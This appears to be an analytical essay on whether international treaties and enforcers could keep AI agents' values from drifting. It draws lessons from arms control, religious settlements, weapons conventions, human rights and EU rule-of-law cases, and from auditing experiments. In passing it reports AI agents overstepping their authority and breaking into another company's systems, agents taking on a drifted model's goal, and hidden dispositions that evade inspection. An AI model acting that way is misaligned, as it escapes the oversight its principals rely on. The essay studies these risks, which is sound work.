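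SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited missiles with multiple warheads, but it never came into force. START I, which limited the number of warheads, took effect in 1994, 22 years after the freeze. Warheads were harder to count than launchers because satellites can photograph a silo but not what is inside the missile. To deal with this, SALT II counted every launcher for a type of missile as holding multiple warheads once a country had tested that type with them.

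An AI treaty could borrow this rule and treat every copy of a model as having the worst disposition that any copy had shown in a test. Inspectors would then not have to examine each copy. But an agent can act on a disposition that nobody has ever tested, whereas a country had to flight-test a missile before relying on it, and its rival could watch the flight.

### From one gas to another

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. Industry replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. The treaty's supporters wanted companies to find substitutes, and nobody was trying to evade it.

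Even so, the exchange was a good one. The protocol's annexes now give each gas's warming effect over a century, compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. The figure is 10,900 for CFC-12, a common refrigerant, and 1,430 for HFC-134a, which often replaced it. Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a, tonne for tonne, ended the damage to the ozone layer and removed about 87% of the warming. In terms of the battleship example, s was about 1, but the substitute was far less harmful. The remaining problem was that the world kept using more refrigerant.

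Governments noticed this fairly early. In 1997, the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the greenhouse gases to be limited, and in 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them to the Montreal Protocol. The Kigali Amendment added them in 2016, 29 years after the original treaty, and requires countries to cut HFC use by 80 to 85% by the late 2040s. Measuring HFCs was not the main obstacle, because companies make and sell them by the tonne.

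### Why training compute may become a worse proxy

No treaty limited AI training in 2025, but competition moved away from the largest training runs anyway. Each main version of OpenAI's GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the trend. It used much less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably took less computing than GPT-4.5's, though GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

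The explanation is mostly post-training, the further training a model receives after pre-training on a vast body of text. Until recently, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much more productive ways to post-train models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding, and post-training a smaller model was quicker.

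A treaty with a limit just below the size of GPT-4.5's training run would have banned GPT-4.5 but might have allowed a better model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty partly addresses this problem by also restricting post-training and research, which a single threshold would not do. The threshold would also have to be low to matter for long, since Epoch AI expects any ability that appears in the leading models to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

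The shift looks smaller if inspectors count all the computing a developer uses. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's estimated spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A cap on total computing would have been harder to evade than a cap on the final training run.

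But inspectors would still have to decide what counts toward the total. A large model can generate training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the computing that trained the large one. If that computing were left out, a developer could keep a large model from before the treaty and use it to improve a series of small ones that each stayed under the limit.

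The move away from large runs may also be temporary. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, but doubted that such growth could last much more than a year. It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year after that forecast, but outsiders can only estimate its training compute, as Epoch AI did for GPT-5. Even if the forecast was right, one change in training methods had already made an old threshold about ten times too high, and another change could do the same.

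### A shift that nobody can count

Developers who can't get more chips will try to get more out of each agent. They might make it smarter, which would not matter here, or they might make it bargain harder and give up less easily. A more persistent agent may also be more likely to overstep its authority, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Whether a cap on chips would push developers in this direction depends on s, and for dispositions even the sign of s is unknown. Ruthlessness may substitute for having many agents, in which case a cap would make it more valuable. But it may be useful mainly when a company runs millions of agents at once, and then a cap would make it less valuable. Researchers could begin to study this by giving simulated companies different limits on computing power and seeing which agents they keep.

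Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers can also respond to unmeasurable work by restricting the activities that compete with it. In their model, an employer should let a salesperson on commission do more private business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. Where dispositions can't be measured, a treaty might similarly restrict how often developers replace their agents. In the earlier example, a type with a 5% advantage took 188 generations to replace nearly all the others. If each generation had to last three months instead of a week, this would take 47 years instead of 3.6.

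Developers would probably then compete to gain a larger advantage from each replacement. If the advantage rose to 20% per generation, the takeover would take only about 50 generations, or less than 13 years. That would still be a useful delay, and inspectors could check when developers replaced their models.

When competition moved to something their treaties didn't limit, the naval powers, the nuclear powers and the parties to the Montreal Protocol all had a new quantity they could limit. Post-training is countable too, since it also uses chips. The historical cases may give too hopeful a picture, because when competition moves to something uncountable, it is less likely to lead to a treaty that historians can write about. For instance, missiles became much more accurate in the decades after SALT I, and neither SALT II nor START I limited accuracy.

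But a government could at least measure the accuracy of its own missiles, whereas a developer may not know that its agents' dispositions have changed. In that case, it could not report the change, and its employees could not expose it. And the quickest of the three remedies took eight years, even though it concerned ships, which anyone could count. In the example with weekly generations, the unwanted type would have taken over in less than half that time.

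## Have treaties restrained values before?

Diplomats have sometimes tried to use treaties to preserve things that are much harder to count than ships or missiles, such as a territory's religion, a laboratory's purpose or a country's commitment to democracy. Each time, they had to choose a visible sign of what they wanted to preserve, and the outcome depended heavily on that choice.

### Religion in the Holy Roman Empire

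The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let most princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Subjects who disliked the choice could sell their property and leave. Prince-bishops, who governed land as well as a diocese, had less freedom. Under the ecclesiastical reservation clause, a prince-bishop who left the Catholic Church was to lose his office and its income. The clergy who elected bishops, known as the cathedral chapter, could then replace him with a Catholic. The clause was meant to keep the Church's lands Catholic, and the visible sign of a bishop's allegiance was the religion he declared.

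The clause worked against an open breach by a powerful bishop. Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg, the archbishop of Cologne, announced his conversion in December 1582 and soon married. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and his vote would have given the Protestants a majority. The Pope removed him, the chapter elected Ernst of Bavaria, and Bavarian and Spanish troops enforced the decision in a war that lasted until 1588.

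In parts of northern Germany, the same change happened without a conversion. Lutherans gradually took over several cathedral chapters, which then elected men who were already Lutheran, as Bremen's did in 1567. Catholics protested that this broke the treaty, while Protestants replied that they had never accepted the clause. No one in Bremen announced a conversion as Gebhard had, so there was no obvious moment to intervene. Emperor Ferdinand II did not order the return of such lands until 1629, when his armies were winning the Thirty Years' War. The order helped prolong the war.

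An AI treaty would have the same gap if it withdrew the licence of any agent whose values changed. A company could keep each licensed agent's values unchanged until the agent retired, then replace it with a successor that had different values from the start.

With some exceptions, the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, returned church property to whoever had held it on 1 January 1624 and let subjects keep the rights of worship they had enjoyed at any time that year. Officials could settle a dispute with records and witnesses, without asking what anyone believed. A ruler's conversion no longer changed his subjects' church. When the Elector of Saxony became Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony's churches stayed Lutheran.

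The Holy Roman Empire's courts heard complaints under the Peace of Westphalia, which France and Sweden guaranteed, but princes also retaliated on their own. In 1719 the Catholic ruler of the Palatinate seized the Calvinists' part of the main church in Heidelberg. Prussia and Hanover closed Catholic churches in their own lands, and the ruler returned the Calvinists' part the next year.

These rules kept offices and public worship fairly stable for a long time after thirty years of war, but they did not control what people believed. Salzburg was legally Catholic, yet many families in its mountains had stayed Protestant in secret for generations. An inspector who looked only at public worship would have counted them as Catholics until they declared themselves. In 1731 the archbishop ordered their expulsion, and about 20,000 people left.

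### The purpose of a laboratory

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for bombs, so whether the ban applies depends on what the operator intends. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

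The Soviet Union, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, set up a vast secret weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid the programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the United States was cheating too, until he visited its former weapons sites in 1991. A party that keeps its promise may still fail to reassure its rival if nobody can verify its purpose.

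The Soviet programme was deliberate cheating that thousands of people knew about, so it should have been easier to find than drift. But because nobody had the right to inspect, the failure is weak evidence of what good inspections could have found.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans chemicals according to their purpose. It adds lists of dangerous chemicals, compulsory declarations and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The treaty did less about weapons that countries didn't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but a joint investigation by the UN and the inspectorate found that Syria used sarin in 2017.

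The lists also fell behind. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. The purpose clause already banned it, but the parties did not agree to list this type of weapon until 2019. An AI treaty could likewise combine a general ban on certain dispositions with a list of tests that experts could extend without renegotiating the ban. Inspectors would probably still find mostly the dispositions those tests covered.

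### How governments treat their own people

Human rights treaties come closer to governing a disposition, because they concern what officials do to people in their power, often in secret. Expert committees review each country's reports but cannot punish anyone. Researchers usually judge whether the treaties work by using scores based on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International.

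*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, compared 166 countries over almost 40 years on torture, genocide, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally scored better than those that hadn't. But after she accounted for other differences between countries, ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected. She suggested that governments earn praise by ratifying, and that where monitoring is weak, this praise can relieve the pressure for real change.

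Beth Simmons reached more hopeful conclusions in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She tried to separate a treaty's effect from countries' reasons for joining it by using influences on ratification that should not affect abuse directly, such as how many countries in the region had already ratified. Treaties made the most difference in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so, where people could use them in court and in campaigns. Stable democracies had less to change, and citizens of stable dictatorships had little chance to use the treaties. If she is right, treaties are enforced mainly by people within each country.

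All these studies depend on scores whose meaning may have changed over time. Suppose officials abuse 10% of prisoners at first and 6% later, while investigators go from finding 30% of cases to finding 60%. Recorded abuse rises from 3% to 3.6% of prisoners, although actual abuse has fallen by 40%.

In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss tried to correct annual human rights scores for changes in the standards behind them. His statistical model let those standards become stricter, but assumed that records of mass killings and executions, which researchers revise as evidence emerges, meant the same in every year. The corrected scores rose over recent decades, and using them changed the correlation between ratifying the Convention against Torture and respect for rights from negative to positive.

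In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) objected that the result depended on the rare mass killings. They replaced the data on lesser violations, such as torture, with random numbers, and the model produced the same improvement. When they let all the measures count similarly, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his conclusion in a reply. After decades of data collection, experts still disagree about the direction of the trend.

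AI inspectors could face the same problem, because better audits would make developers look worse even if their agents had not changed. But inspectors could run the newest audit on stored copies of old agents, while today's investigators cannot go back and inspect the prisons of 1980.

### Coups and slower changes

Some regional organisations have rules to protect democracy. The African Union, for example, suspends governments that take power unconstitutionally. Its charter on democracy also forbids constitutional amendments that obstruct a democratic change of government.

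The African Union treats coups more harshly than constitutional changes that keep a president in power, as it did in Guinea. In 2020 President Alpha Condé introduced a new constitution that allowed him to run for a third term, which he won. The Union did not suspend the country. When soldiers overthrew him in September 2021, the Union suspended Guinea within a week.

Slow changes are now the more common threat to democracy. In *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg identified 217 periods since 1900 in which countries became less democratic. About 70% of those in the current wave, which they date from 1994, were gradual erosions under leaders who had come to power legally. Such a leader may fill a court with allies one year and help a friend buy a newspaper the next, and each step may be lawful.

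Daniela Donno's *Who Is Punished?* (2010) examines how regional organisations responded to flawed elections. The organisations were less likely to act when the seriousness of the violation was uncertain or when the country was strategically important. Monitoring by outside observers made action more likely. This suggests that better evidence of slow change would help, but would not remove the political reasons for ignoring it.

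Rules against coups have a mixed record. Jonathan Powell and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa*, linked a decline in African coups to rules adopted by the continent's organisations. But between 2020 and 2023 soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, so being easy to detect did not guarantee that coups would be deterred. Organisations react faster to coups partly because coups are visible, but also because the leaders who vote on suspensions are incumbents. They have an obvious interest in punishing soldiers who overthrow presidents and much less in punishing presidents who stay too long.

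### Values as law in the European Union

The European Union has gone unusually far in making values a legal duty. Article 2 of its treaty lists them, including democracy, equality and the rule of law, and Article 7 lets the other governments suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of them. The European Commission, the Union's executive, began this procedure against Poland in 2017, mainly over the independence of its courts. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018.

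Neither Hungary nor Poland lost its vote. Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt* explains that ministers held regular hearings on Hungary but never voted. The next step needed the support of four-fifths of the member states, and taking away Hungary's vote would have required all the other states to agree. For years, Hungary and Poland could each count on the other to refuse.

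Withholding money was easier, because it did not need unanimity and the Union could attach specific conditions. In 2022 it suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds over corruption and public contracts, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. Other funds were also blocked until Hungary changed its laws. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reports that the Commission released that sum after Hungary passed a new law on the judiciary. The release came the day before EU leaders met to discuss membership talks with Ukraine, which Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had threatened to block. The Commission denied a connection, but it is hard to judge a country strictly while needing its vote on something else.

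Both cases changed course after elections. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after a coalition led by Donald Tusk had replaced the government but before several of the promised court reforms had become law. Disagreements over values continued. In July 2026, a Polish ruling against recognizing same-sex marriages from other EU countries set up another possible clash with the Union (Lavers, 2026, *Poland’s top court rejects recognition of same-sex marriages from other EU countries*).

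Hungary's voters removed Orbán in April 2026 after 16 years. In May the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, agreed with the Commission on 27 main targets and more than 100 others. EU governments lifted the 2022 measures in October (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for another €10 billion, according to Ion (2026), in *Ungaria, la un pas să primească 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR*. The conditions it met included joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and publishing more information about public contracts. The unmet condition concerned an evaluation of tax rules, and officials expected only a minimal penalty for missing it (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

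Four days later the Parliament debated whether Hungary now respected the Union's values well enough to end the Article 7 procedure. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) reports that the centre-right, Magyar's own political family, wanted to end it, while social democrats and Greens wanted more proof. Népszava calls Article 7 a purely political process because it lacks the concrete conditions attached to the money. The Parliament had no list of reforms to check, as the Commission did, and no agreed way to tell when a country's values had recovered.

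There is little sign that the pressure changed the values of either the old Polish government or Orbán's, but it may have helped to replace both governments. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports that in the same debate Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat, argued that Orbán's system had collapsed because the Union stopped financing it in 2022. Magyar campaigned on recovering the money, which gives her claim some support, but one election with many causes cannot prove it. If Dobrev is right, the Union influenced governments in the way proposed for AI agents in the second view, by changing which types survive.

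### When a court judges values

On 21 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice found for the first time that a member had broken Article 2 itself. The case, C-769/22, concerned a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted content portraying homosexuality or gender reassignment, supposedly to protect children. Lobina and Martínez (2026) note that an unprecedented 16 member states supported the Commission's case. In its press release, *Values of the European Union* (2026), the Court describes "a coordinated series of discriminatory measures" and rejects national identity as a justification.

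The Court counts only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches of the values, as De Groot explains in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (2026). Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, welcomes this high threshold in SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026) because it protects national sovereignty. She thinks only structural rules that cause serious and systemic violations of rights would meet it.

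Slow drift would rarely do so, at least until it had gone a long way. The Court also had a definite act to judge, a law that Hungary's parliament passed on 15 June 2021. Even then, the ruling took nearly five years and came just after the election that removed Orbán. The Commission would have had to bring a second case to seek a fine. Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) reports that in October the new parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the restrictions on portraying sexual and gender diversity, though Human Rights Watch had warned that the planned changes left other provisions used to ban Pride marches.

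Two parts of the Court's approach could still help with gradual change. In the ruling on Hungary, it considered the measures together, which makes it harder for a government to escape by dividing a serious breach into small steps. An earlier ruling, *Repubblika*, forbids members to lower their protection of the values after joining, which gives each country a baseline, much as the year 1624 did in the Empire. But the ruling on Hungary would be harder to apply to a series of small changes that nobody coordinated.

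Critics doubt that anyone can apply such broad words neutrally. Bauer (2026), in *Is Wokism One of the European Fundamental Union's Values?*, accuses the Court of interpreting them in a highly ideological way. Orbán's party also complains that the Union is too lenient with his successor. In Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026), which mainly gives the party's side, a party politician objects to Brussels praising a government that removed the president and reorganised the Constitutional Court. A treaty on the values of AI agents would probably attract similar complaints.

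### Whether treaties change their members or choose them

Countries that join a treaty may behave well because they already agreed with it. Suppose there are 100 countries, and half of them abuse 2% of prisoners while the other half abuse 10%. If 45 of the better countries and 15 of the worse ones join a treaty, members abuse 4% on average and non-members 9%, so the treaty would look successful even if it had changed nothing.

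George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) suggested in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states mostly keep their treaties because the treaties mostly require little more than the states would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance may therefore show that the promises were easy to keep.

Researchers have tested whether treaties change countries' behavior by studying an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments abroad. Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, concluded that much of the difference came from the kind of country that accepted it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) then compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. Values are harder to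 observe than payment restrictions, so it should be even harder to tell whether a treaty about values changed its members or attracted those that already held them.

Selection alone does not explain Hathaway's results very well, because some countries with poor records readily join human rights treaties. When joining brings praise and breaking the promise has few consequences, governments can sign without meaning to comply. A strict AI treaty would probably have the opposite problem, with powers whose agents were already restrained joining easily and the power most in need of restraint staying out.

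A more hopeful theory holds that membership in international organisations changes values. Officials meet repeatedly, have to justify what they do in shared terms, and may come to believe their own justifications. David Bearce and Stacy Bondanella (2007) found that countries that belonged to more of the same organisations came to vote more alike at the United Nations. But similar votes could reflect bargaining as well as shared convictions.

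In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms* (2005), Liesbet Hooghe found that senior European Commission staff strongly supported European integration, but that this support owed more to their experiences in their home countries than to working at the Commission. Judith Kelley (2004) examined policies on ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia. Persuasion alone seldom overcame strong domestic opposition, while the prospect of joining a European institution often did.

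That incentive is gone once a country has joined. The Union therefore has considerable leverage over candidates but much less over members, a problem De Groot describes that is known as the Copenhagen dilemma. Socialisation probably happens sometimes, but these studies give little reason to rely on it when values and interests conflict.

### What carries over to AI agents

Stored copies of earlier AI agents would give inspectors a better baseline than the courts enforcing the Peace of Westphalia had, since those courts had to reconstruct the religious conditions of 1624 from documents. Inspectors could also examine agents for hidden dispositions more freely than a decent government could investigate its citizens' private beliefs, unless AI systems turn out to deserve similar protection.

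Slow enforcement is a serious disadvantage. In the example with weekly generations, the unwanted type could have replaced nearly all the other agents in the time between Hungary's law and the judgment. Human institutions could adopt faster procedures, but haste would make false accusations more likely.

People inside the countries also helped treaties restrain governments. The activists and judges Simmons describes used human rights law because they wanted what it promised, and Soviet scientists who defected could reveal their programme because they understood its purpose. When AI agents' values drift, there may be no such insiders, except perhaps the agents themselves. They might report changes in one another, but if they had all drifted in the same direction, they might see nothing wrong.

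Socialisation could also be much stronger among agents than among diplomats. In the stock-trading experiment, some models adopted another model's changed goal after only ten steps of working from its record. Contact between countries' agents might therefore quickly spread either a treaty's values or drift, depending on which agents the others learned from.

Hungary changed direction because its voters could still remove a government after 16 years in power. People might need a similar power over AI agents, such as the ability to retire a whole population and restart stored copies of an earlier one. A treaty could require every party to keep that ability and prove it in regular drills, which inspectors could watch without knowing what any agent values.

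## Can several enforcers hold a standard when they may drift too?

Restarting stored copies of earlier agents helps only if whoever decides whether to restart them still cares about the old values. The governments, inspectors and AI overseers that enforce a treaty face much the same competition as the agents they watch, and their values can change too.

An enforcer can fail in two ways. It may stop wanting to enforce the standard, perhaps because its economy has come to depend on agents that don't meet it. Other parties could at least notice this by counting the cases it drops. Or it may keep enforcing the standard but interpret it differently. Suppose a treaty forbids agents to manipulate people, and one enforcer gradually comes to think that manipulation means lying. It would then pass an agent that uses only true statements to frighten a lonely customer into buying something. Its inspectors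 would still file reports and impose fines, and they might not realise that their interpretation had changed.

A higher body could watch the enforcers, but it could drift too. Alternatively, several enforcers at the same level could watch one another.

### How much protection independence gives

Suppose five powers enforce a treaty by majority vote, and each has a 10% chance of drifting by some date. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least three drift is

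10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This is less than a tenth of the risk with a single enforcer. Now add a 5% chance of a shared cause that moves all five. The chance that a majority drifts becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%

Even 101 enforcers would lower this only to about 5%. Cutting the chance of a shared cause from 5% to 1% would instead lower it to about 1.8%.

Majority voting is a reasonable compromise between requiring all five powers to agree to a sanction and letting any one of them impose it alone. If all five must agree, one drifted enforcer can block a sanction, and there is a 41% chance that at least one has drifted if the powers drift independently. Hungary and Poland could protect each other in this way under the European Union's Article 7. If any power can act alone, enforcement stops only when all five have drifted, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance under the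 same assumption. But there is then a 41% chance that some drifted enforcer can punish parties for keeping to the original standard.

Enforcers can do better still if they correct one another. Suppose each of five enforcers has a 2% chance of drifting each year, independently of the others. If nobody corrects them, the chance that a majority has drifted after ten years is about 4.6%. If they find and correct every drifted enforcer at the end of each year, the chance that a majority drifts in any of the ten years is less than 0.1%. Officials could restore a drifted AI overseer from a stored copy, but they would have to persuade a drifted government to return to the standard. Mutual correction also fails if all five drift together, because each will look normal to the others.

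### Why enforcers may drift together

Competition is a shared cause of drift among enforcers. Enforcement takes money and staff that each power could use to grow faster, so all of them are tempted to enforce less, especially when rivalry is intense.

New technology can also change many societies' values in the same direction. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of farming, which led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so societies that had never met could have changed in the same way. If foragers had made a treaty to preserve equality, all its enforcers might have stopped upholding it because their own values had changed, without anyone corrupting them.

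AI overseers could share more causes of drift than governments do. Five governments might each retrain the same downloadable base model, and any hidden tendency in it could then appear in all five overseers. Overseers built on different models may still have learned from much of the same text, including false stories planted to influence them. The governments might also buy training data or software from the same supplier, and one faulty update could then affect every overseer in the same week.

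Human inspectors would share these weaknesses if they relied on the same AI tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the outside investigators as saying they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which had much worse judgement than human researchers. Inspectors from five countries could face the same mass of records and all give it to the same leading model.

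Governments could test whether their overseers are independent by secretly altering 1,000 agents and giving all of them to every overseer. Suppose 5% of the alterations are undetectable to every overseer, and each overseer independently misses 10% of the rest. Each would then miss about 145 agents. If all their misses were unrelated, any two overseers would both miss about 21 agents, but here they would both miss about 60. The excess would reveal a shared weakness, though only for the kinds of change the testers thought to make.

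### One interpreter or several

Finnveden and colleagues discuss a related choice in *AGI and Lock-in* for an institution that uses AI systems to check other AI systems. The institution could give each checker its own full understanding of the institution's goal, or it could have a central source interpret the goal and have the checkers verify that other systems intend to do what that source wants.

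For a complex goal, they tentatively prefer the central source. The institution could then put a lot of effort into getting one interpretation right. Checkers would only have to establish whether an agent can predict the interpreter's answers fairly well and is motivated to follow them. They could test its predictions by asking the interpreter. An agent facing an unfamiliar case could also ask the interpreter, while one that only roughly shared the goal might act on its own reading.

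If each part of the institution interpreted the treaty for itself, small differences could lead to conflict. Suppose a treaty has 20 ambiguous clauses, and each of five interpreters has an independent 95% chance of keeping the original reading of each clause. The chance that all five keep every original reading is only about 0.6%. They would almost certainly disagree about something, and one might punish conduct that another considered lawful.

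A single interpreter with the same error rate would misread one clause on average, but every enforcer would follow the same reading. The danger is that if the interpreter drifted badly or somebody corrupted it, every enforcer would apply the wrong standard.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone else uses the result. In the example, a panel of five that voted on each clause would have about a 2.3% chance of misreading at least one of the 20 clauses, compared with 64% for a single interpreter. The panel's members would need different designs and training, because five copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

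Such a panel might already be a central ruler, and Bostrom uses "singleton" broadly enough to include it. But it matters more whether the enforcers can reject its interpretations. The EU's Court of Justice interprets EU law for every member but has no police. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the EU court had exceeded its powers in a ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany and closed them in 2021, after the German government promised to respect the EU court's authority.

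AI enforcers might not be able to refuse the interpreter's readings. If designers built every power's police robots to always obey the interpreter, its readings would in effect be orders, and whoever controlled it would rule all five powers. If the robots could refuse, the powers would stay separate but might again act on conflicting readings. One compromise would let only governments reject a reading and require them to do so publicly within a fixed time. A government that had drifted might still reject a good reading, but the others would know and could respond.

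### Which of Ostrom's conditions depend on visible conduct

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) offers some of the best evidence that people can enforce rules on one another without a ruler. She compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that had failed with ones that their users had managed successfully for a long time. The successful ones tended to have accountable monitors, penalties that started small, and rules that the users could help change.

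The monitors were either users or answerable to them. In Alanya, a fisher who had the right to a good spot that day would notice at once if another boat was in it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official who caught a farmer grazing too many cows could keep half the fine. In both places the monitors were looking for something visible, and they would have found it much harder to monitor how greedy their neighbours were becoming.

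Accountability also works only while the people who hold the monitors to account still care about the standard. Fishers can see when fish become scarce, but if a population's values change, its members may no longer be able to see the change as a loss.

Small first penalties suit drift fairly well, because the drift may not be the party's fault and the evidence will often be weak. In the earlier example, only 15% of an audit's accusations were right. Fining every accused country heavily would be unfair, but each might accept a second audit. Heavier penalties for repeated or more serious breaches would require inspectors to measure how far an agent's values had moved, so this condition also depends on visible conduct.

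Each power could design its own tests for a common standard. Agents would then find it harder to learn all the tests, and a single flaw would be less likely to affect every enforcer. But a power could gradually choose tests that its own agents were likely to pass, so the other powers would need the right to run their tests on those agents too.

Each of Ostrom's successful cases affected between 50 and 15,000 people in a single country. Many of these people expected their children to use the same resource. A treaty among rival states governing millions of AI agents would lack these advantages.

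### When companies choose their own auditors

Monitors can also fail because they compete for work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had needed an outside audit every year since 1996. The rules looked strict, since the regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

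But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

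Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, and 73% of the reported readings were just below it. When the colleges took their own readings, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

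The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced it the most. They had good reason to take the audits seriously, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

The old system had dozens of audit firms, but their number did not protect it because they all depended on the plants for work. If the regulator had asked five of them to vote on a plant's emissions, all five might well have answered falsely. An auditor known for leniency could expect more business, so competition could favour leniency even if no auditor's values changed.

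The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For instance, higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat readings would be less effective if lenient auditors could still expect plants to rehire them.

A treaty could easily copy the random assignment and central payment. Repeat readings would be harder to copy. The colleges could measure the same chimney again, usually within a couple of weeks, and everyone agreed on what counted as a correct reading, but no one has an equally reliable measure of an agent's values. Officials could instead mix secretly altered agents in with the real ones and pay inspectors partly according to how many of the altered agents they found.

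### What the arrangements of 2026 can check

AI companies began giving some outside evaluators much more access in 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, nearly the same access as its own staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block their reports and can remove only certain kinds of information from them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

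METR is more financially independent than auditors were under the old system in Gujarat. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access to their models. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and even an evaluator that doesn't need a company's money needs its permission to return. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group.

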